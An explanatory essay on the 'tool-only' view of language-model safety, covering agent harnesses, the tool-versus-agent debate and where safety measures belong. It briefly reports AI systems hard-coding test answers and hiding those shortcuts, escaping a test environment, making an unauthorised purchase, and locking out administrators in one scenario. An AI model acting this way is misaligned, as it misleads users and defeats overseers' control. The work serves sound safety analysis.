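# Is a language model safe because it only produces text? The "tool-only" view and the feedback loop

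## How a text generator becomes part of a system that acts

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Text on its own cannot spend money or delete a file. People who hold the tool-only view conclude that a language model is safe as long as it only produces text, which people are free to use or ignore, and that it is dangerous only if its user is. Critics answer that people routinely pass the text to software that acts on it and returns the results, which makes the model part of a system that can do harm or get out of control. Judging between the two views requires knowing what the model computes and what the software around it adds.

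### What the model computes

Before the model runs, ordinary software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence that should continue with "Berlin". A good model gives "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" an even smaller one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) defines the model as a function from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary. The model's behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, which training adjusts.

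A list of probabilities is not yet a text. A few lines of ordinary code pick one token from the list, add it to the end of the text and run the model again on the longer text. Given "Mary had a", the model might put most of its probability on "little"; given "Mary had a little", on "lamb". The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

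Here P(x₂ | x₁) means the probability of the second token given the first. The code does not always pick the most likely token, because that tends to give formulaic, repetitive text. The same prompt can therefore lead to different outputs on different runs. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a setting called temperature that controls the choice of token. Low values suit factual questions, and higher ones give more varied text.

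The same explainer shows why next-word prediction can do more than its name suggests. When the text so far introduces a Python function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, the most likely continuation is working code. Programs and commands are text too, and a model that has learned from enough of them can write them. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, because next-word training alone does not make it do so reliably.

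A language model is a function that runs only when called, and it carries nothing over from one call to the next. A chatbot's apparent memory of a conversation usually comes from software that resends the earlier messages with each new one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, where every request is self-contained and the text sent to the model grows with the conversation. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the first generation of chatbots as a single pass through the model, with no lasting memory and no outside loop.

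### From a single answer to a loop

Turning such a model into something that acts takes little extra software. In early 2024 CSET called the step relatively straightforward. A simple program reads the model's text as commands and carries them out. The developer lists the available commands in the text that goes to the model, along with the format for requesting them. Codex, for example, lists a tool named "shell", which runs commands on the user's computer. When the model's output contains a request in the specified format, the program executes it. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers, states that "the model never runs anything on its own."

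The surrounding program is the harness, which some authors call scaffolding. It is ordinary software that runs the model's commands, returns the results and calls the model again. An agent is a model together with a harness that lets it take many steps towards a task without a person carrying out each one. Usage varies a little at the edges. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats the loop as essential, since a system that answers once and stops is only a generator, while *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts a single call as the most minimal case of an agent. In its barest form the loop looks like this:

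```
text = instructions + list of tools + task
repeat:
    output = model(text)
    text = text + output
    if output contains no command: stop
    text = text + result of running the command
```

The model does its work in the line `output = model(text)`, which stands for the whole token-by-token process described above. Everything else is conventional code that a programmer can read and change. Suppose a user asks an agent to correct a misspelt file name in a folder of recipes:

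| Turn | The model writes | Ordinary software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A command to list the folder: `ls recipes` | Runs the command and adds the result to the text: bread.txt, suop.txt, tart.txt |
| 2 | A command to rename the file and list the folder again: `mv recipes/suop.txt recipes/soup.txt; ls recipes` | Runs the command, which changes the disk, and adds the new listing to the text |
| 3 | A sentence: "I renamed suop.txt to soup.txt." | Finds no command, ends the loop and shows the sentence to the user |

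The second turn sets up a feedback loop, in which a model's output changes something and the changed state becomes its next input. The model produced only text, but a file on the disk now has a different name, and the user approved neither command before it ran. Programming agents normally work this way. Bolin points out that their main output is often the code they write or edit on the user's machine, and that the closing message only signals that the work is done.

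Working harnesses add a lot to the six-line loop above. In Anthropic's version, the loop continues for as long as the model keeps requesting tools. It ends when the model gives a final answer, reaches a length limit, produces a preset stopping phrase or refuses. A single request to Codex can set off hundreds of tool calls, enough to overflow the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. Codex then replaces the history with a condensed version, so the harness also controls what text the model receives at each step. Harnesses can also check commands, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leaves the reasoning entirely to the model. In its design, the harness restricts where commands run but does not re-evaluate the model's outputs. The six-line loop has no checks, so it runs any command in the right format.

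Errors can also compound over repeated steps. CSET observed in 2024 that longer plans fail more often when each step has some chance of failing and one failure can spoil the whole plan. If each of a hundred independent steps has a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing them all is only about 37 per cent. An agent that detects a failed command from the returned text and tries something else can succeed much more often. At the time, CSET judged agents largely too unreliable for real use.

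### The description and the inference

The tool-only view combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the model has no aims and does nothing unless called. The second, inferred from the first, is that the model is safe.

The description is correct about calls, and a harness does not change that. In the recipe example, the model ran three times because software called it three times. Whether the description is also right about aims is harder to settle. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), a philosophical paper, accepts "next-token predictor" as an accurate name for a system trained in this way but objects to the word "just". Even if the tool-only view is right about aims, the inference, which is what the two sides dispute, still needs the further premise that a person stands between the text and its effects. Whether that premise is true depends on the harness,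 so facts about the model alone cannot establish it.

The phrase "only produces text" is ambiguous because it can refer to a model or to a product built around one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. A language model produces only text wherever it runs, but a system that contains one may rename files, place orders or send messages. A defender of the tool-only view can reply that it was always meant for the case in which a person reads the output and decides what to do. That position is coherent, but it attributes the safety to the person's role, so it no longer applies when somebody changes that role.

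### An assistant that reads email

Discussing where the safety comes from requires separate terms for the model and its surroundings. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) define most of these terms in a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research. An assistant that sorts a person's email, and may or may not be able to send any, can illustrate them.

A *capability* is something a model could do if it had every resource the task needs. The assistant may be able to write a convincing letter in its owner's style, and it has that capability even without access to a mail account. An *affordance* is a resource or channel in the environment through which a model can affect the world, such as a shell, an email account or a network connection. The assistant cannot send the letter without a channel for outgoing mail.

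A *permission* authorises a model to use certain affordances for certain purposes. The owner might connect an account that can send and receive messages, but authorise the assistant only to read them and prepare drafts. Stix and colleagues note that a system can have access without authorisation, or authorisation without access. For example, it may be able to reach a social media site without permission to post there, or have permission to post but no way to reach the site.

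Permissions also differ in how reliably they limit what the system can do. Codex states some of them in the prompt, including which folders the model may write to and when it should ask the user. It also runs shell commands inside a sandbox, a software-enforced barrier, but the sandbox does not cover tools from other suppliers, which have to provide their own protection. For the email assistant, an instruction not to send anything only influences the model's output, while an account that rejects outgoing messages prevents sending whatever the model writes.

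*Propensity* means what a model tends to do with the capabilities and access it has. Two assistants with the same account and the same authority to send messages might behave differently, with one asking its owner before it answers a stranger and the other answering at once. *Deployment context* means how people use a system and the setting in which it runs. A wrongly sent message matters little when the assistant sorts newsletters but may matter a great deal when it handles instructions for a hospital. The stakes can also differ within one setting, as Stix and colleagues show by comparing a military system that transliterates archive documents with one that helps select targets.

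One paper classes capabilities and propensities as intrinsic to the AI system, and deployment context, affordances and permissions as extrinsic. Its practical advice is mostly about the extrinsic factors and includes *least privilege*, the security rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs. Under this rule, an assistant that only sorts mail could not send it.

### Degrees of loss of control

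Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer effectively direct, correct or stop an AI system. An unwanted email is a long way from that if the owner can simply disconnect the assistant. To separate small failures from large ones, Stix and colleagues rank events by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They arrive at three degrees:

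- *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. In one case they cite, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without consent, although the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one published scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, and recovery is slow even after people take the systems offline.
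- *Strict loss of control* covers harm that is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues based the boundaries on a review of 130 works. Forty scenarios in those works fitted at least one of four official or consensus definitions of loss of control, and 12 of them were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is a cost of about $1.4 billion, adapted from a United States assessment of national risks. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. None fell below the threshold, which is one reason Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control proper.

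The scheme is more useful as a vocabulary than as a measurement. It uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so its chart cannot represent an event that is very damaging but quickly stopped, or one that does little damage but cannot be stopped. For example, a program that copied itself beyond anyone's reach and then did nothing would be hard to place.

Other definitions of loss of control cover different cases, so two writers can agree on every fact of an incident and still disagree about whether anyone lost control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, that would include the Operator purchase, although Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters intended this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that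 there be no clear path to regaining control, which excludes the purchase, but it includes cases in which people cede control passively. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) ask whether developers can still reliably predict or steer a system, but they study only systems that actively seek power, which leaves out passive cases.

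At the end of 2026, a language model without a harness is unusual. Liu reports that all frontier models ship inside general-purpose harnesses, some of which run commands and edit files on the user's computer. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Pharos, a mathematical agent that Liu describes, worked autonomously for 20 hours to produce a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture.

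## The argument that tools are safer than agents, and the replies

The debate over tools and agents predates today's language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI safety group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed advanced AI would pursue goals and neglected AI that only advises people. That passage, which circulates on its own as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. In this debate, "tool" means a whole system that gives people information, unlike the "tools" that a harness offers a model.

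### Display or execute

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The software scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky argued that because the software has no overall quantity to maximise, it has no reason to trick the driver into following its advice.

He reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to two sets of instructions, which amount to this:

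```
Tool:   find the action that scores best on the chosen measure
        display it, with its likely results and the alternatives

Agent:  find the action that scores best on the chosen measure
        carry it out
```

Programmers can choose to display the result of a calculation whenever they can separate the calculation from what follows it. Karnofsky thought they could separate the two in nearly all existing software. IBM's Watson answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidate answers with a score for each.

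Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an oracle AI, a system that people confine to answering questions. The writers he had read imagined an oracle as an AI with its own goals, confined to a box and controlled by force. A tool in his sense needs no box because it has no goals to restrain. It may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but that would be a mistake rather than a deception, and a user who can see the alternatives and their predicted results might notice it. Karnofsky concluded that an AGI in tool mode could be extremely useful and far safer than the same AGI in agent mode. He also expected tools to be the normal form of AGI, partly because he suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence consists of considering and scoring actions before carrying any of them out.

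One of several objections Karnofsky had already heard was that a system may need more data to score its options well, and that collecting data is itself an action. He answered that a tool works from the data it has and, if more would help, can display what to collect and why. He added that people could later let it skip review for particular kinds of collection, once experience had shown that those worked as intended. Each review that people drop moves one kind of action from "display" to "execute", so Karnofsky's own plan for a tool includes a gradual, supervised route towards an agent.

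Another objection was that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky replied that anyone who lets a powerful system act before knowing it is safe is ignoring ordinary caution, and would ignore the institute's safety theories too. He thought the right response was security that stops people from launching unsafe agents. This reply preserves his claim that tools are safer than agents, but it makes the outcome depend on security measures separate from the tool.

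### Adding a loop

Karnofsky had tried out the argument a year earlier in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). They discussed an imaginary "Google Maps AGI" that would predict the results of every available action and report the best. Tallinn thought such a system inherently unstable, because somebody could connect it to a trivial "master" program that queries it for the best action, carries that action out and repeats the process. He imagined a master program that repeatedly queries the system for which packets of data to send over the internet in order to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

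Tallinn's master program is effectively a harness. When he asked whether adding such a loop would be trivial, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." Karnofsky was unsure how much a program could achieve by sending data, compared with a well-funded person who has a body, but he did not dispute that someone could write the loop.

A defender's better answer is that people have to decide to add the feedback loop. Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects the two, which he thought neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. He expected developers to hold off until they were very confident it would be safe. His answer and Tallinn's objection are both forecasts about human behaviour, and neither changes the description of the tool before anyone connects it to anything.

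Karnofsky called even the unconnected tool enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about a runaway loop. He thought it would be safe if the user meant well and accepted checks from other people, which is the main condition of the tool-only view.

Tallinn's separate objection was to the description itself. He suspected that a function that could predict the whole world would have side effects, such as taking over extra computing resources to work out a hard answer, and that the word "predict" hid this problem. Karnofsky replied that anyone who compares several actions must be able to estimate their consequences without performing them, as people do all the time. The two never settled the point. Tallinn ended by estimating a less than 10 per cent chance, and probably less than 1 per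 cent, that the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, have no side effects and never be used to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky thought their remaining differences were more about philosophy, and guesses about how people would use such a system, than about computer science.

### When the answer is itself an action

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the instruction to display sounds simple only because the example is a road map. Deep Blue, the chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason would be a tree of billions of possible continuations, too many for the user to check. A more advanced system might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but nobody could confirm by reading the sequence that the protein would fold as predicted, so the user would still have to trust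 the answer.

Yudkowsky argued that the obvious fix, requiring plans that the user can understand, creates a new problem because the software must then choose among possible explanations according to their effect on the user's mind. In an example he adapted from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the disease is incurable and death is near, and the patient, in despair, dies by suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the prediction came true, so a system that selects explanations for accuracy could rate this answer highly. If designers make it select for good outcomes instead, it may choose a falsehood that leads the user to do something beneficial.

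According to this reply, the description of the tool is wrong if the software chooses its words for their effects on the reader, because displaying those words is then a way of acting through the user.

A defender can answer that the software need not take the reader into account. Google Maps draws a route by fixed rules, regardless of how the driver is likely to feel about it. Designers could likewise make any tool print the best action, its predicted results and the runners-up in a set format. The disease example goes wrong because the system scores its own message as one of the options. A tool in Karnofsky's strict sense would score only the treatments open to the patient. A reader's comment under Karnofsky's text points out that the system can predict either what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the program outputs that action. Only the second prediction makes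 the message part of the calculation.

The fixed format does more to limit manipulation than to help people check answers, since the system can still print a plan that nobody can evaluate. Some answers are easy to test even if they are hard to understand. A laboratory can make the protein and observe how it folds, and a proof checker can confirm a long mathematical proof. A twenty-year plan for an economy has no comparable test, and people would already have acted on the plan by the time a mistake became visible. A later section covers experiments on how readily people act on a model's text.

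Yudkowsky also questioned the "calculate" step in Karnofsky's sketch, which scored every possible action. No program can do that for a hard problem. Researchers took about 30 years to prove that any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer and that some positions need all 20, and they did it by inventing new mathematics and writing new code. A system that produced better answers than people would have to do similar work, so the "calculate" step may involve a good deal of activity. Yudkowsky left open the possibility that such a system would turn out to be the best option, but he denied that a phrase such as "just make suggestions" was precise enough to guarantee safety.

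### Pressure to drop the human step

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen made the fullest case that people will turn tools into agents. The "want" in the title is a metaphor for the pressure on users and developers to do this. The argument is partly economic and partly about learning.

The economic part relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up only some of its steps. If human review takes a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Suppose a model writes a command in one second and a person takes nine seconds to approve it. Review accounts for 90 per cent of the time, so even an infinitely fast model would make the process only about 11 per cent faster, while dropping the review would make it ten times as fast. As the model gets better and faster, more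 useful work is lost while waiting for the person.

Human review may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people and computers play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used software to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, in Gwern's account, teams increasingly won because opposing players made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern adds that the more users trust a tool, the less they check its answers. If users carry out whatever a tool displays, it can therefore act like an agent without any change to its code.

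Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. A textbook case is a program that must find the cut-off on a scale above which every item is defective. If it learns from items picked at random, it needs a number of items that grows roughly as 1/*ε* to get within an error of *ε*. If it can choose which item to test next, it can halve the remaining range each time, and the number grows only as log(1/*ε*). For an error of one in a thousand, it needs roughly 10 items instead of 1,000. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, the Go program that first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. YouTube got better results when it replaced a model that predicted the next video with one that accounted for the later effects of its recommendations.

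Gwern offers a short proof that the best agent must perform at least as well as the best tool, because an agent could choose only to communicate, as a tool does. As Gwern acknowledges, this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also covers performance but not safety, so a hospital could accept it and still choose a tool for safety reasons.

Defenders can fairly reply to the learning argument that many of the "actions" on Gwern's list take place inside the computer, such as deciding which part of an input to focus on, how long to compute or which examples to train on. A system could do all of these and still only display its answer. AlphaGo, for example, played against itself on a simulated board, but the finished program could suggest moves to a human player. Developers can therefore get the advantages of letting a system act during training without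 letting the finished product act, although this kind of training may change what the system tends to do.

The economic argument is harder to answer. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, and a defender of the tool-only view can add that people may save time by reviewing a whole plan at once instead of every command. These points reduce the economic pressure to adopt agents but do not remove it. Yet even if the argument is correct, it shows only that people will turn tools into agents, not that a tool is dangerous while it remains one. If anything, it explains why people might give up a safer arrangement.

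Two other points in Gwern's essay do challenge the description. One comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) Gwern quotes at length. Bostrom suggested that software running a powerful search for solutions might need to plan the search, and that the plan could begin with acquiring more computers and removing anyone likely to interrupt. If the software carried out this plan, it would act before displaying anything. The danger exists only if the software can affect the outside world, so a defender would propose cutting off that access.

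Gwern also calls Google Maps itself a possible "secret agent", because drivers follow its routes and so change the traffic, their phones report the new traffic back, and the company presumably tests changes to the product to increase its use. This is a feedback loop in the previous section's sense, even though every driver is free to ignore the advice. Karnofsky's description still fits the part of the software that computes a route, but it fits the whole service much less well.

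Karnofsky later became less confident. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he said that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He also now thought that the transparency he had counted on would be extremely hard to achieve with modern methods. He still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he added that he had once thought the distinction between tools and agents probably explained why experts seemed unconcerned about AI risk. After getting to know the field, he concluded that there was no established body of experts on the subject.

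### A tool without visible scores

Language models only partly fit Karnofsky's argument, because they lack much of the transparency that made Google Maps reassuring. They have no step that scores actions, since a token's probability is not a judgement that acting on the text would turn out well. When a model writes a command to delete a file, the user cannot see a ranked list of alternatives with their predicted results. The user can ask for alternatives and reasons, but the reply is more generated text and may not reflect how the model arrived at the command.

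The choice between displaying and executing does survive, because it lies in the harness. A programmer can replace the final line of the six-line loop, which ran the model's command, with this:

```
show the command to the user and stop
```

With that line of code changed, the same model only gives advice. Any language model can run this way, and the change takes almost no effort. Karnofsky was right that programmers could keep this option open in very capable software. But changing the line back is just as easy, as Tallinn would have pointed out.

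Language models also differ from route planners in how they are trained. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from software that nobody had built to achieve results in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that current training methods give two reasons to expect it. Models learn by imitating text that people wrote, and people deceive one another and try to protect themselves. Developers then reward the models for answers that human raters like, which can favour pleasing the raters over telling them the truth. A chatbot in display mode has had both kinds of training, so its users need evidence of its honesty that they would not need for a route planner.

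In a 2023 online discussion, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, one participant credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing systems that generate answers on request, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate because developers were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could. Frontier models now ship inside harnesses as standard, so that judgement looks sound as a description of the market, but it does not address Karnofsky's claim about safety.

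### The best case for tools today

Recent defenders of tools accept that language models can act as agents, and try to design systems in which that matters less. In *Role Architectures*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2023) observes that these models became highly capable without having goals of their own, since next-token training gives them no stake in what happens in the world. He concludes that they have refuted the claim that intelligence entails goals. He also warns that they readily play agents, including the power-seeking machines of fiction, and that later training on human ratings could give them strong preferences.

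His solution is to divide a large task into limited roles. One model proposes plans, others criticise and evaluate them, people choose one, and further systems carry it out in small steps that people can review and revise. Each role has fixed inputs and a fixed range of actions, and each job starts without memory of the last. A short job can still produce a long-term plan. No single proposal or evaluation carries high stakes, so the arrangement can tolerate models that usually do what people intend but occasionally make serious mistakes.

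This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection about checking, because other models can examine a plan that is too long for one person. It helps less if the models share blind spots. Drexler's design also depends on people keeping the roles separate, and he acknowledges that adding long-term memory easily breaks the limits. He describes, with some irony, a company whose models read the internet, where users post the models' outputs. That would create lasting memory and a feedback loop even though nobody designed an agent.

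Bengio and colleagues propose changing the model as well as its surroundings. Their 2025 paper treats agency as a matter of degree, depending on a system's affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be intelligent but would not pursue goals. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer is true. Researchers could consult it directly. It could also serve as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that sways the result, users could ask what would happen in a world where the system did not exist.

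*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a formal argument. Its main requirement is that training never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The training data stay fixed during a run, and observations made after release can be used only in a later run. The data also separate facts from reports, so that "someone wrote that X" does not count as "X". This should lead the predictor to explain why people write what they do, whereas an ordinary language model learns to imitate them.

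Their central result limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set threshold even with a guardrail in place:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

All possible predictors can be grouped by how well they do on the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many wrong safety judgements that all fit together, which a predictor is very unlikely to produce by chance. They expect C to be small because nothing in training favours such a pattern.

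The inequality is reassuring only if C and R are small, and the 2026 paper argues that they are without measuring them in a trained system. It also lists requirements for the step that separates facts from reports but gives no finished method. Still, this is the most serious answer so far to the worry that a tool might develop hidden aims. The paper also addresses the effects of the answers themselves. When several different predictions would each come true if published, separate code chooses among them by explicit rules that people can inspect. Somebody still has to write those rules, so Yudkowsky's problem of choosing what to show is easier to see but remains unsolved.

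Neither paper claims that a Scientist AI would have to remain a tool. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that someone could turn it into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and telling it what happened after each action, which is how Tallinn's master program works. They would rely on guardrails, security and law to prevent this. The 2026 argument does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. Its guarantee also does not apply to ordinary chatbots, because their training violates its main requirement.

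Margaryan (2025) offers a different defence in *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute that responds to the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent and not a tool. For Margaryan, an agent acts with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct, which current machines cannot do. People should therefore set the goals and keep AI firmly under their control. This is a useful reminder that responsibility stays with the people who build and run a system, but it is weak as an argument about safety, because a program can delete the wrong files whether or not it has intentions. Margaryan also warns that people may grow too dependent on their tools, a concern close to Gwern's point about checking.

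Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the book's website, argues that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and so cannot make them docile just by wanting to. It notes that models invent answers even when told to admit ignorance. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values without solving the problem, and users reported that it hid some of these shortcuts. OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The page adds that AI companies are building agents deliberately, because customers and investors want them.

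Invented answers are the kind of error that Karnofsky allowed for. The o1 case shows what can happen when software carries out a model's commands, but it is weak evidence about a model that only answers questions. The hidden shortcuts are the most damaging to Karnofsky's position, because code with a hidden shortcut is just as misleading when the model only displays it, and a user who trusts the code may run it. Bengio and colleagues could reply that this is why they want to train models differently, but that reply would defend a tool that might be built, not the chatbots people already use.

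### Safer is a different claim from stable

The replies bear on two separate quantities. Let T be the expected harm from a system that people leave as a tool, A the expected harm from the same system as an agent, and *c* the share of such systems that people convert. The average harm is then:

average harm = (1 − *c*) × T + *c* × A

Karnofsky's central claim is that the harm from a tool, T, is much smaller than the harm from an agent, A. Yudkowsky's objections to display and Bostrom's worry about search are reasons to think T is larger than it looks. Tallinn's master program and Gwern's economic argument concern *c*, the share of tools that people convert into agents. If T is 1 and A is 10, the average harm is 1 when nobody converts a tool and 9.1 when people convert nine in ten. In the second case, Karnofsky could be right about every system that remained a tool, and the world would still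 get very little of the benefit. For a disaster that nobody can reverse, even the average understates the danger, because one converted system might be enough to cause it.

There is some theoretical support for the claim that T is smaller than A. With the same model and the same questions, removing automatic execution removes one way to cause harm and adds no new one through software. A person can still make things worse by intervening, as the chess players did when they clicked on the wrong square. Where reviewers are competent and have time to think, a tool should be safer, and how much safer depends on how well they can judge the answers. The value of *c* depends on what people choose to connect and how much access they grant, so arguments about the nature of tools cannot determine it.

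## Whether safety belongs to the model or to its surroundings

If so much depends on what people connect to a language model, it may be a mistake to call the model itself safe or unsafe. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, questions about a model's safety are meaningful only if they specify the context in which people will use it.

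### Information the model lacks

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email to trick the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests of their own, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails aimed at a particular person. Yet the email can be ordinary, perhaps mentioning an urgent deadline and asking the recipient to open a document. The harm is in the document, which the attacker has no reason to show the model. A colleague with a real deadline might ask the model for exactly the same email, so a model that refused to write every possible phishing email would have to refuse to write emails at all.

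Narayanan and Kapoor note that most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns synthetic biology in general, and that legitimate researchers ask the same questions. A propagandist does not need false sentences. They cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A model that wrote only true sentences could still supply accurate news summaries, to which the propagandist could add misleading context.

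Better training cannot separate two requests that look identical, so developers have to trade off refusing marketing departments against helping attackers. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, are a different problem. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may eventually fix them, but an attacker who asks for a plain email doesn't need a jailbreak.

They conclude that defences against misuse must sit mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. A company that hosts a model can also review accounts after the fact. This is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, because reviewers can look at hundreds of queries together and may already know of an attack that used the output. Nobody can do this kind of review on a copy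 of a model that an attacker has downloaded and runs privately.

The essay is mainly about misuse, so its argument is narrower than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents, biased output and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process. They make exceptions for output that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They also think it makes sense to study the model itself when the worry is that people rely too much on its legal or medical advice. They think training and testing models has some use but is far from sufficient.

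The first version of the essay listed sexual images of people who had not consented as another exception. A reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person consented, so the case is not an exception. Many developers block all nude images anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is worth the loss of some legitimate uses, whereas a block on all emails would be hard to justify. In practice, the choice depends on how much legitimate use a blanket refusal would prevent.

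The argument is strongest for a chatbot that writes one email at a time. An agent often receives the whole job. If it picks the targets, writes the email, builds a fake login page and sends everything out, the model's input contains plenty of evidence of fraud, so the model could refuse the job without refusing to write emails in general. An attacker willing to take the trouble can still bring back the original problem by splitting the work between separate sessions or doing the incriminating parts by hand.

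Accidents need a different argument, because nobody is hiding information. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, its owner would gladly have supplied whatever information was missing. The surroundings still matter, since a backup makes the loss much less serious. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a safety engineering method to AI. The method treats people, organisations and machines as one control structure and attributes safety failures to a loss of control within it. An investigator using this method would examine the model's command and also ask why the harness ran it, who set the permissions and why there was no backup.

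### When the model is the right place to intervene

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to the essay. O'Keefe thought that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment context, and that deciding which is best takes skill and care. O'Keefe considered blanket statements that rule out either kind unhelpful.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. "Safety is a model property" could mean that someone can tell whether a deployment is safe by examining the model alone. Narayanan and Kapoor deny this. It could also mean that changing the model changes how safe a deployment is. Their essay gives no reason to doubt this weaker claim, which is all that O'Keefe's reply requires. For example, a hospital that changes only its model may well get fewer wrong drug doses.

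The remaining disagreement is about whether to look first at the model or at its surroundings. For misuse by skilled attackers, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case. Eric Rescorla, in a July 2026 report on AI and security, also concluded that preventing such misuse is impractical and expressed little confidence in safeguards built into the model. For other harms, O'Keefe's case-by-case approach works better. *Mapping AI Policy*, a 2026 primer from the Institute for Law & AI, advises policymakers to identify the harm precisely and then the actor best placed to prevent it. For phishing, that actor may be the email provider. For sexual images of children, it is often the model's developer, and for a deleted folder, it is probably whoever set the agent's permissions.

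### How the position developed

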